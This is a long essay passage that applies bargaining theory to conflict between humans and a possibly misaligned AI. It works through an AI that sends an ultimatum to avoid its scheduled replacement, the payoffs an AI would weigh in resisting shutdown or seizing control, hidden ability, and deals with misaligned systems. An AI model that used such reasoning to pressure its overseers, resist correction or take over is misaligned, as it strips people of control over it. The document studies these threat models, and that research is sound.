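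Call the AI's discount factor d_A and the humans' factor d_H. Let x be the share the AI gets when it proposes, and y the share humans get when they propose. The AI offers humans just enough that they don't gain by waiting to make their own proposal, so 1 − x = d_H × y. Humans reason the same way when it is their turn, so 1 − y = d_A × x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − d_H) / (1 − d_A × d_H).

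If the discount factor is 0.95 for the AI and 0.8 for humans, the AI gets 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83 of the surplus. If the factors are reversed, it gets 0.05/0.24, or about 0.21. Patience matters much more here than making the first offer. If humans had made the first offer in the first case, the AI would still have got 0.79.

A believable final offer would give the AI nearly the whole surplus, as in the ultimatum game. This is the main reason a stronger side would rather issue an ultimatum than haggle, but the gain is much larger for an impatient AI. In the earlier example, where a fight is worth 0.6 to the stronger side and the surplus is 0.2, a successful ultimatum would get the AI just under 0.8. Haggling would get a patient AI about 0.77 and an impatient one about 0.64.

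If a refusal means war, the patient AI should issue the ultimatum only if it thinks the probability that humans will accept is above 0.83, while the impatient AI needs a probability above only 0.21. So an AI that would do badly in ordinary negotiations has the most reason to issue an ultimatum, and it may not be the strongest AI.

Humans could also use the time spent on talks to look for the AI's copies or secure their power stations, and a short deadline limits how much they can do. If preparation would help humans enough, the AI does better by striking without warning, as in the previous section.

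Mohseni lists speed of action alongside patience and commitment as sources of bargaining power, and Rubinstein's formula gives an idea of how much speed could matter. Suppose a month's delay reduces the surplus's value to either side by a fifth. Humans need a month to agree on each counter-offer, because a company board and two ministries have to approve it, while the AI replies within the hour. The humans' discount factor is then 0.8 and the AI's is more than 0.999, so the AI gets over 99 per cent of the surplus by haggling and would have little use for an ultimatum.

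It is less clear that the AI would be the more patient side. Software doesn't grow old, and a system that cared about the distant future might lose little by waiting a year, while a minister may have an election in the spring. But an AI whose controllers can modify it or shut it down at any time might have reason to hurry. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes AI systems in that position as being in "a desperate situation" by the standards of their own goals.

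The risk of replacement works like impatience. Suppose an AI would otherwise have a discount factor of 0.99, but in each round there is a one in five chance that its developer replaces it. Its discount factor falls to about 0.79, and against humans with a factor of 0.95 it gets only a fifth of the surplus. The humans may be in no hurry, since the system keeps working while they talk. Developers also release new models every few months, which weakens an old model's position further.

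The system in the Friday case expects to be replaced at six in the evening, so it would do very badly by haggling. It is unsurprising that its message set a deadline of noon. If it had a copy on servers that the company couldn't reach, it would negotiate much more patiently, even if the copy never attacked anyone.

### Whether humans would be better off than before AI

Mohseni built his model to compare a peaceful bargain with the world before AI. In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, which is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to them, where s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63, the pre-AI baseline. If AI makes resources five times as productive, s is 5, and a share of 0.2 gives humans the same payoff.

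The humans' disagreement point can be lower than this baseline because without a deal they might lose a war with the AI, or lose land and energy in competition with it. A shopkeeper who pays protection money is better off than if the gang had burned down the shop, but worse off than before the gang came to town. Bargaining theory implies only that each side does at least as well as its disagreement point, so it doesn't establish Barnett's claim, which is about the baseline.

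Two of the model's quantities describe the leverage humans have over the AI. The first is the AI's independence, θ. The AI works at full productivity if humans get enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going, and otherwise at a fraction θ of it. θ ranges from 0, where the AI can do nothing without humans, to 1, where it doesn't need them. The second is γ, the harm humans can do to the AI if talks fail, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full productivity.

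Without a deal, an AI that doesn't care about humans at all keeps all the resources but produces only θ, less the γ that humans destroy. With a deal, it produces 1 − x, so it prefers the deal only if x is below 1 − θ + γ. Humans can be better off than before AI only if that limit is above the share they need. The table shows the results for s = 5, assuming that a share of 0.05 would keep human work and institutions going.

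| AI's independence (θ) | Harm humans can do (γ) | Most the AI would concede | Human payoff at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

Humans need 0.2, and a fully independent AI would concede that much only if they could destroy more than 0.2 of its output. Mohseni doesn't count this as a partnership, because the AI concedes resources only under threat and would do better if there were no humans.

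When γ is zero, the AI's capability doesn't affect the condition, because a more capable AI produces more both with a deal and without one. Otherwise, capability matters because it changes γ. If humans can destroy 30 units of output and the AI can produce 100, γ is 0.3. If the AI can produce 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 30, γ falls to 0.03.

The table shows the most the AI would concede, and it may not have to concede that much. Mohseni's second proposition covers an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, such as one that can make a believable final offer. Humans then get either their payoff from the disagreement point or their payoff from the share that keeps them working, whichever is larger. If failed talks would leave humans with half of what they had before AI, the AI can offer them a share of about 0.08, which gives them that half, 0.32. This is true even if θ is 0 and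 the AI can't produce anything without them.

In this model, Barnett's claim can fail without a war, and even while the AI still needs people. The claim holds if humans would lose nothing from failed talks, or if they keep enough bargaining power and leverage.

Mohseni gives reasons for the trends that make his conclusion gloomy, but he assumes them rather than deriving them. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent, gains bargaining power and has less to fear from human attacks, while humans have more to lose if talks fail. The model also treats humanity as a single bargainer, except in a later result about competing groups of suppliers. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several similar groups, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would get if talks failed. A group has leverage if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere,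 such as advanced chips, and the rest of humanity then depends on how that group treats it.

Mohseni answers several arguments for a more hopeful outcome. Competition between AI systems for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. Comparative advantage, the principle that a weaker producer can still gain from trade with one that is better at everything, shows only that humans would add something, but they need to add more than the share they live on. *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* likewise concludes that comparative advantage alone won't guarantee that people do well.

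Some very unequal partnerships in nature have lasted, such as the one between our cells and their mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. But one single-celled organism lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the same job, and American farmers kept far fewer horses and mules once they had tractors.

Another argument is that growth will reduce the share of resources needed to support humans. Mohseni agrees, but says that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to provide that share. I think growth helps more than his answer suggests when humans can still do some harm.

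If AI made resources 50 times as productive for humans while its own output rose tenfold, humans would need a share of only 0.02, and a γ of 0.03 would still be enough to secure it. This effect has a limit, because people would still need some land, food and energy however good the technology became.

Barnett would reply that an AI which no longer needs people has little reason to harm them. He compares future humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who rarely get in anyone's way. Mohseni accepts that humans keep their baseline if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have. But an AI could make people poorer without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and electricity. Barnett concedes that people harm wild animals in this way when they clear forests, but he expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate and make agreements.

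### Deals with an AI that could lose

Open bargaining has better prospects when the AI is strong enough to be dangerous but would probably lose. Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of seizing control, and the attempt would leave each side 0.05 worse off. The attempt is then worth 0.15 to the AI and leaves humans with 0.75, so both sides would prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.15 and 0.25.

To get the deal, the AI has to reveal that its goals differ from its developer's, and the developer can then switch it off. If the developer promises 0.2, coming forward is better for the AI than attacking only if it thinks the chance that the developer will keep its promise is above 75 per cent. At present developers retrain or retire models that turn out to be misaligned, so an AI would have little reason to trust such a promise. Better security would make a deal easier to reach. If it cut the AI's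 chance of success to 0.1, attacking would be worth only 0.05, and the AI would do better to accept a promise of 0.1 even if it thought the developer only slightly more likely than not to keep it.

A research proposal called *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* aims to make such offers possible. One of its examples is an AI that could almost certainly take over but wants to avoid the small risk of failing, so it offers to take 99.9 per cent of the reachable universe and leave humans the rest. The proposal recommends accepting this over a fight that humans would almost certainly lose, but acknowledges that anyone who receives such an offer has already failed catastrophically at alignment. It also discusses how an AI could disclose its plans without people using the information against it. One suggestion is for each side to send an AI delegate into a sealed computing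 environment, which would release only the agreed terms and then erase the delegates' memories. Both sides would have to trust whoever built the environment.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes letting AIs own property, sign contracts and bring legal claims, which would give them less reason to hide what they want. Barnett expects the first misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world, so they would either try to escape or try to persuade people to give them more freedom. He gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Theft or fraud might get it shut down, which would mean fewer paperclips, but with property rights it could earn money and buy them openly.

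Byrnes compares this to giving burglars our money so they don't have to sneak in at night. An AI that can own property can get more paperclips than one that can't, but it might get still more by also starting a pandemic. Whatever the law allows, a capable AI will look for ways to break it. Barnett replied that humans also want different things and mostly obey the law, because crime usually leaves them worse off. Byrnes thinks most people obey mainly because they care what others think of them, and he doesn't expect an AI to share that motive. Alex Mallen, another commenter, preferred a narrower arrangement in which developers keep their controls, pay AI systems, and promise them autonomy once there is good evidence they can be trusted.

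The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein made the fuller case for such rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). In their basic game, humans and an AI each choose whether to attack or leave the other alone. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000.

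Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs through trade. If, for illustration, trade raised the value of peace to 5,500 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still do better to attack if it expected an attack, so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. Contract rights would also let people sue an AI that broke a promise, and Schelling saw being open to such lawsuits as a useful privilege of corporations.

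This works only while the AI wants something that humans sell. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". In Mohseni's model, the gains from trade likewise shrink to nothing as the AI becomes independent. Courts could still protect people by penalizing attacks on them, but somebody has to enforce the judgments. If another AI enforces them, people's safety depends on how much that AI cares about them.

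### Paying for disclosure without paying for threats

Any system of deals also gives AIs a reason to become more dangerous. In the example above, the developer has to offer more than 0.15 to an AI with a 0.2 chance of seizing control, but only a little over 0.05 to one with a 0.1 chance. If offers follow this rule, an AI could triple the offer it receives by finding a second way out of the developer's network.

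A fixed payment would remove that incentive but leave out the most dangerous systems. A payment of 0.1 would attract the AI with the smaller chance of success, but the more dangerous one would still do better by attacking. A developer who wants those systems to come forward therefore has to pay them for being dangerous or reduce their chances of success by other means.

Software companies face a milder version of this problem with hackers. Many pay outsiders who report security flaws, and call the police on anyone who demands money for not using one. A developer could treat AI systems the same way, and pay only after a system has handed over a flaw that engineers can check and repair. This would stop well-behaved systems from claiming to be misaligned to collect the money. But the AI would have to give up its leverage before it received anything. It would need to trust the developer more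 than a hacker needs to trust a company, because a hacker can at least go to court.

Refusing to concede works best against threats in Schelling's strict sense. If an AI would prepare some harm only to win a concession, and knows that the developer never concedes, it has no reason to prepare the harm. A refusal does nothing to stop an AI that wants to do the harm anyway, and a deal would be most useful with that kind of AI. In the Friday case, the engineers would have to decide by noon which kind had written to them.

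## The case that humans would set the deadline first

In the Friday case the AI system sent the ultimatum, but the company had already set its own deadline by scheduling the replacement for six o'clock. The company could do that because it could still switch the system off. If AI keeps growing stronger, any threat people can make against it will be less effective next year than today. That would give people more reason than the AI to make demands early, or to act early without making any.

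### Why the weakening side moves first

Fearon treats preventive war as a commitment problem, as a two-period example shows. Humans and an AI divide one unit in each period. Each side loses 0.1 units if they fight, and whoever wins a war in the first period takes both units. Humans would win with probability 0.8 now but only 0.1 later. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 units to them.

If humans keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most the whole first unit. In the second period, the cost of fighting would cancel out their small chance of winning, so the AI could keep the whole second unit without provoking a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to humans, which is less than they can expect from fighting.

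Both sides lose from this. If the AI gave humans the first unit and 0.6 of the second, humans would get 1.6 and the AI would get 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it can expect from a war now. But nothing would make the AI hand over the 0.6 in the second period.

The outcome depends on how far the humans' chance falls and on who makes the final offer in the second period. Fighting now is worth 1.5 in every row of this table.

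| Humans' later chance of winning | Best peace if the AI makes the later offer | Best peace if humans make it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

If humans would have a 0.7 chance of winning a later war, peace can be better than war whoever makes the offer, but if that chance is only 0.1, humans fight even if they will be the ones making the offer.

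Humans in this example fight now to avoid having to give up the unit in the second period. They don't expect the AI to attack them then, because they would concede without a war. Fearon stresses that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the Gulf's oil would have let it demand a higher price. By the same reasoning, showing that a future AI would never attack anyone would not remove the motive for acting against it now.

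The two sides also agree about the odds and fully understand each other's aims, so better tests of AI ability wouldn't solve the problem and might make it more obvious.

The historian A.J.P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, but they seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

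### Sudden and gradual shifts

Powell shows that bargaining must fail when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides save by not fighting (the bargaining surplus). If a war would destroy a fifth of everything and both sides are very patient, bargaining fails when one side's chance of winning suddenly drops by more than 25 percentage points.

If humans' chance of winning a war declines slowly, the AI has time to compensate them. Suppose the two sides divide one unit every year without end, and each year's unit is worth 90 per cent of the one before. A war would destroy a fifth of the total, and humans make the offers. As before, their chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Fighting at the start is worth 6.4 to them. If the whole fall happens within a year, the best peace they can get is worth about 3.5, so they fight. If their chance falls by 0.1 a year for seven years,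 the AI can let them have everything until the fall is complete, and peace is worth about 6.6. The AI accepts seven years with nothing because it will take most of each unit afterwards. If the same fall took six years, peace would be worth only about 6.2 and humans would fight.

A power shift can pass peacefully if it comes slowly enough for the two sides to keep renegotiating terms, even if the same shift would start a war if it came overnight. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect the shift towards AI to be large, and the last two are also reasons to expect it to be fast. Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, which gives companies a reason to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. And AI systems could speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. He cites the political scientist Jack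 Levy, who argues that a fast shift leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an understanding.

The evidence for sudden jumps is weaker than it first looked. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of them disappear when researchers replace all-or-nothing scoring with a finer scale. The bargaining model also depends on a jump in the chance of winning a conflict, which a jump in a test score may not produce. A modest improvement, on the other hand, might matter a great deal if it were the last thing a system needed to escape its developer's network.

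### A deadline instead of an attack

The two-period example gives humans a reason to fight, but not yet a reason to send an ultimatum. They should send one if the AI can meet a demand that leaves both sides better off than war. The obvious demand is that the AI stop growing stronger. If it did, humans would keep their 0.8 chance of winning in the second period too. They could then take 0.8 of each unit, or 1.6 in all, and leave the AI 0.4. Both sides would do better than by fighting, which would give humans 1.5 and the AI 0.3.

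The demand has a natural deadline, because humans must act before their chance of winning falls. It is also credible, because if the AI refuses, fighting is worth 1.5 to humans and waiting is worth only 1.0. In Schelling's terms, the demand is a warning, since humans would want to carry it out. If their later chance of winning is 0.7, however, they might do better by backing down, so the AI would have reason to suspect a bluff.

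Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to limit its own strength, or transfer some of it, to avoid an attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Similarly, an AI that wanted more computing power could give humans control of the power stations that supply it. But humans would have to check that it had done so and that it had no other source of electricity.

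Goldstein thinks the most important demands would be especially hard to settle because they are about power. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist an off-switch, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Accepting the switch also weakens it in every later negotiation. If humans agree to let the AI improve itself, each improvement weakens them instead.

States have faced the same difficulty over strategic territory. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and a war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons for the refusal was that the Finns didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press them for more.

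Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because permitting a limited improvement means permitting a limited shift in power. Earlier work on territory suggests that he is too pessimistic. Powell reports Fearon's result that two sides never fight as long as small concessions only slightly change their chances of winning a war. The rising side asks for a little at a time, and agreeing never leaves the other side worse off than fighting would. War becomes possible when a single concession makes those chances jump. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the jump has to be at least 0.25.

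An AI could therefore bargain for a tenth more computing power each quarter, as long as no single increase made it suddenly far stronger. Humans could keep the peace this way and still end up with very little, since each small concession makes the next one harder to refuse. An off-switch is harder to divide because it either works or doesn't. Humans might still agree to one that covered only some of the AI's copies, though the AI would then depend on the copies it didn't cover.

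### Halting development

Mohseni studies a milder preventive action, in which humans halt AI development while they can. His model has two periods. If humans halt after the first, both sides keep the agreement they already have. Otherwise, humans make a new agreement with an AI that is more capable and may need them less. Humans halt whenever the new agreement would give them less than the old one. If they would halt at given levels of AI independence, AI bargaining power and harm to humans from failed talks, they would also halt at higher levels.

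Suppose, for illustration, that humans have a 0.3 share of resources today. If AI has made resources five times as productive for them, this share is worth 0.78 to them, and the AI produces 0.7 with the rest. The next AI would be ten times as capable and wouldn't need humans at all. If humans let its development go ahead, they would end up with 0.32, half of what they had before AI, so they halt it. But if the AI could bind itself to leave them a share of 0.35, they would get 0.83 and the AI would produce 6.5, so both would be better off than under the halt.

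Mohseni proves that if the AI can commit in the first period to the share it will leave humans in the second, humans halt development only when no share would make both sides better off. He doesn't think such a commitment would be easy to arrange. It would have to bind a party that may later outthink whoever enforces it, and its terms would depend on each side's bargaining power when they agreed on them. He therefore recommends building the means of commitment while humans can still halt development. It would also work if the AI cared enough about human welfare, because humans would have less to fear from continuing.

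In this model, halting is free and permanent, and humanity decides on it as one party. A real company that halted alone would lose customers to its competitors, who might build the same system a few months later. Its shareholders would also bear most of the cost of halting while the public got most of the benefit, so the people best placed to set a deadline may not want one.

*The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) makes a related objection, that the theory of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The two-period example assumed that a war in the first period settles both periods. But destroying one AI system doesn't destroy the knowledge of how to build it. If another equally strong system might appear in the second period and take that period's unit, fighting is worth less than 1.5. If the probability of this is above 62.5 per cent, humans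 who would otherwise have fought do better to take the first unit in peace.

Humans could also start a war to escape the expense of keeping AI weak. Powell describes a state that can deter its rival only by spending heavily every year, and may prefer to attack so that it can stop. President Eisenhower appears to have considered this in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In the two-period example, suppose humans could keep their chance of winning at 0.8 by spending 0.15 in each period on guards and inspections. The AI would concede at most 1.7 of the 2 units, leaving humans with 1.4 after their spending. They would still rather fight, because they expect 1.5 from a war. A permanent halt to AI development would also need permanent inspections.

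### Trust or pre-emption

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) considers the same problem from the AI's side. The AI in this model earns a reward of 1 for each time step it runs. Humans shut it down with a fixed probability in each step, after which it earns nothing. The AI can seize control at any time, which reduces its reward once by a fixed amount and permanently removes the risk of shutdown.

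In his main example, the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, and the AI values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before. If it cooperates, its expected rewards are worth 50.25. If it seizes control, it loses the current step's reward but keeps all the later ones, which are worth 99. It therefore gains by taking over if the attempt reduces its reward by less than a further 48.75. For a less patient AI, which values each step's reward at 90 per cent of the one before and faces a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per step, the threshold is only about 3.7.

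Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down pre-emptively. If the AI gains by taking over, humans who understand this won't trust it, and an AI that expects to be shut down has no reason to cooperate. He concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by fighting. He finds it unstable even when the AI would neither gain nor lose, because humans would have no assurance that it would hold back.

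The conclusion is much stronger than the model can support. His calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown, and any attempt reduced the AI's payoff by 10, the AI would need a chance of success above 61 per cent to gain by trying. The game between the two sides also fits poorly with the calculation, because humans can shut the AI down first and both sides do badly if they fight at once, though an AI whose takeover always succeeds ought to win. He also assumes that each side knows exactly what the other stands to gain, and his proof is an informal argument from payoffs described only as high, moderate or low.

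The players can't make offers either, but Saklakov's formula suggests that humans could promise to cut the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step. The AI would then take over only if the cost of doing so were below about 8. The promise would keep the peace with an AI whose takeover cost was 20, provided the AI believed it. Humans would have to give up most of their use of the off-switch, which they might need for a system that had deceived them about its goals.

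### Sabotage between rival states

Governments may face this choice over each other's AI before anyone faces it over an AI acting for itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, sets out the best-known version. They expect that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI far more capable than humans, because the rival could either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. States would therefore disable threatening projects, and knowing this would deter anyone from starting one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

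A threat to stop forbidden projects is deterrence and needs no date as long as nobody has begun one. Once a project is under way, a rival that wants it stopped has to set a deadline before the project succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. It treats this kind of standoff as a possible default that is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

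The first of these conditions is hard to meet. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellite images can show a data centre's size but not the algorithms it runs, and that companies may start keeping their best models to themselves for longer. A government with a spy inside the leading project might know enough, but one without would have to choose between attacking on weak evidence and waiting until it might be too late.

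It would also have to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. A limit on the size of data centres would be fairly easy to check, but a rival could get more capability from the same hardware by improving its algorithms. A ban on using AI to automate AI research would address the real worry more directly but would be much harder to enforce. Either way, the rival could advance in steps that were each too small to justify bombing a data centre. If the line is vague, a government can cross it by accident, and its rival can't easily tell whether the crossing was deliberate.

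*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and stronger defences could also make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile attacks, a form of deterrence the paper considers dangerously unstable. A state that could no longer slow its rival with a computer virus would have to accept the rival's lead or start a war, and the rival might doubt it would choose war.

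### Reassurance by the leading state

The leader could instead try to convince its rivals that there is no threat to prevent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States, if it seemed likely to get very powerful AI first, might persuade other countries that it wouldn't use the AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They contrast this with the view of Hendrycks and Adam Khoja that states cannot trust a rival not to use such an AI against them.

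Patell and Guest give two reasons why ordinary promises would be weak. A penalty that looks severe today may later look trivial to a country that has become overwhelmingly strong. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or the old ones find they like having so much power.

Making a large sacrifice in advance doesn't help a government prove its good intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a government that intends to behave well, and 60 to one that intends to dominate its rivals later, because war would also take away its chance to do so. The second government would make any sacrifice that the first would make to avoid the war, so the sacrifice wouldn't show rivals which kind of government they face.

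A deposit with a third party is better in principle, because the leader gets it back only by keeping its word. But if the leader would gain 50 by breaking its promise, the deposit has to be worth more than 50, and a government may not own anything that valuable that it couldn't later take back.

The strongest reassurance would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or reliably refuse to use them. Developers don't yet know how to make refusals fully reliable. Rivals would also have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that no secret systems lacked them. Even a limited AI might help scientists invent a weapon or help engineers build a successor without the limits.

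Patell and Guest are more hopeful when rivals are uncertain, as they would be in practice. Suppose that a rival government would lose everything it values if the United States dominated it, and that a preventive war would destroy a fifth of what it values but remove the danger. War is then worthwhile only if the rival thinks the chance of domination is above 20 per cent. It might think it 80 per cent likely that AI could give a country such power, 70 per cent likely that the United States would get there first, and 50 per cent likely that the United States would abuse its position. Multiplied together, these give a 28 per cent chance of domination. If diplomacy and partial safeguards lowered the perceived likelihood of abuse to 30 per cent, the chance of domination would fall to about 17 per cent, and the rival would no longer want a war. Reassurance can therefore work even if the rival is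 still far from fully trusting the United States.

An AI that wanted to reassure humans would have similar trouble. Years of helpful work would prove little, because an AI planning a treacherous turn would also be helpful until it was ready to act. Its developer might also replace it with a version with different goals, which might not keep the promises the earlier version had sincerely made.

### What a deadline tells a hidden AI

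The side gaining strength normally benefits from waiting. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) note that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will keep the peace while they grow, but they also point to exceptions, including Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A human deadline could create another exception, because an AI system that expects people to stop its growth in March gains nothing by waiting until April. Goldstein warns that the rising side may foresee a preventive attack and strike first.

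*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives a small hint of how this might look. Its simulation put current language models in charge of rival states in invented nuclear crises. In every game between a rising power and a declining one, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. Claude, playing the rising power, argued for bold action even though its conventional forces were weaker. But the researchers had written into the scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so Claude was responding to a deadline they had set.

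In the earlier example of waiting, a hidden AI's surprise attack would succeed with probability 0.5 now and 0.9 in a year, and attacking would reduce its payoff by 0.1. The AI waits if it thinks its developers are unlikely to replace it. Suppose the government then announces that every system of its type must be switched off by 1 March. If the AI expects people to carry this out, waiting past that date is worth nothing to it, while attacking before then is worth at least 0.4.

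The announcement has brought the attack forward but also cut the AI's chance of success from 0.9 to not much more than 0.5. For humans, this is better than doing nothing and worse than switching the system off without notice. A single company could switch its system off overnight, but a government that needed a new law, or several companies acting together, would struggle to hide the date from AI systems that read the news and handle officials' email.

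Humans could shorten the notice, or offer the AI something for giving itself up. The offer would have to be worth more than 0.4 to the AI, after allowing for the chance that humans would break their word. Storing a copy of the AI to run again later might be enough for some systems.

If the order covered only systems that scored above a certain level, it would also recreate the incentive in Mohseni's testing game to hide ability. A date that applied to every system would remove that incentive, but people would have to give up harmless systems along with dangerous ones.

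## Whether AI developers have reason to warn, and what their warnings are worth

The engineers in the Friday case have to judge a message from a sender that knows more than they do. Governments and the public are in the same position when an AI company warns them about its next model. The company has tested the model and they haven't, and it stands to gain or lose from how they respond.

Developers gave many such warnings in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*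 (2026) that companies already had to slow down. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 30 November Amodei proposed binding legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and a few hours later OpenAI called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

In Schelling's terms these are warnings, not threats, since the companies describe what might happen and don't say they will harm anyone who ignores them. But they are building what they warn about, so a listener can reasonably ask why they don't stop.

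### Why a company might warn about its own product

Amodei says he is alarmed by the growing part that AI plays in building its own successors and by the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on outside companies in July. He also says he has worked on AI risk since 2016, before Anthropic existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the July attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the familiar charge that Amodei stirs up fear to protect his market position. She points to his January 2026 essay, in which he grants the strong points of opposing arguments and admits where he could be wrong.

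The usual explanation for why an alarmed company keeps building is that its rivals would carry on without it. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 6 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and its rival gets 8. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 4. A law that slowed both would give each 6, so they might sincerely ask for one while racing as hard as they could. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for shared standards along these lines. OpenAI says it has been making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

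Sceptics think the companies want rules because rules would hurt competitors more. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". (Regulatory capture means an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it.) Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account that takes his side, quotes him as saying that loss of control and mass unemployment are legitimate worries. He objects that companies exaggerate them far beyond the evidence. Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, observes that a general pause would suit a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the revenue would continue.

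A waiting period for the most advanced models would also put the leading companies at a disadvantage, since it would give followers time to catch up. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, and that these companies would end up writing the rules themselves. His objection, reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), is stronger for a company trying to join the leaders than for small companies far from the frontier, which the rules would leave alone.

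A warning might also protect a company from blame. Investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed, and Anthropic said in the prospectus it filed in October that safety measures could slow its progress and cost it revenue. But a company that has publicly called its product dangerous would struggle to claim after an accident that nobody could have foreseen it.

A law would protect a company better if obeying it shielded the company from lawsuits. Amodei opposes this in his November essay. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the rules, and wants states to stay free in most areas to pass stricter laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A month earlier, however, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he had criticised a leaked Anthropic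 draft bill. The bill would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing.

A warning can also be publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable, which may appeal to customers and investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the race to slow down. The company listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei's second essay came out eleven days later. But Karpf's main objection is that an industry shouldn't police itself, which would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere.

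One company, or even one person, can have all of these motives at once. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) finds both a solid argument and a self-interested story in Amodei's June 2026 proposal to let the government block unsafe models. How far a company's interests distort what it says matters more to a listener than which motive is the real one.

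### How much a biased speaker can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that when the speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies.

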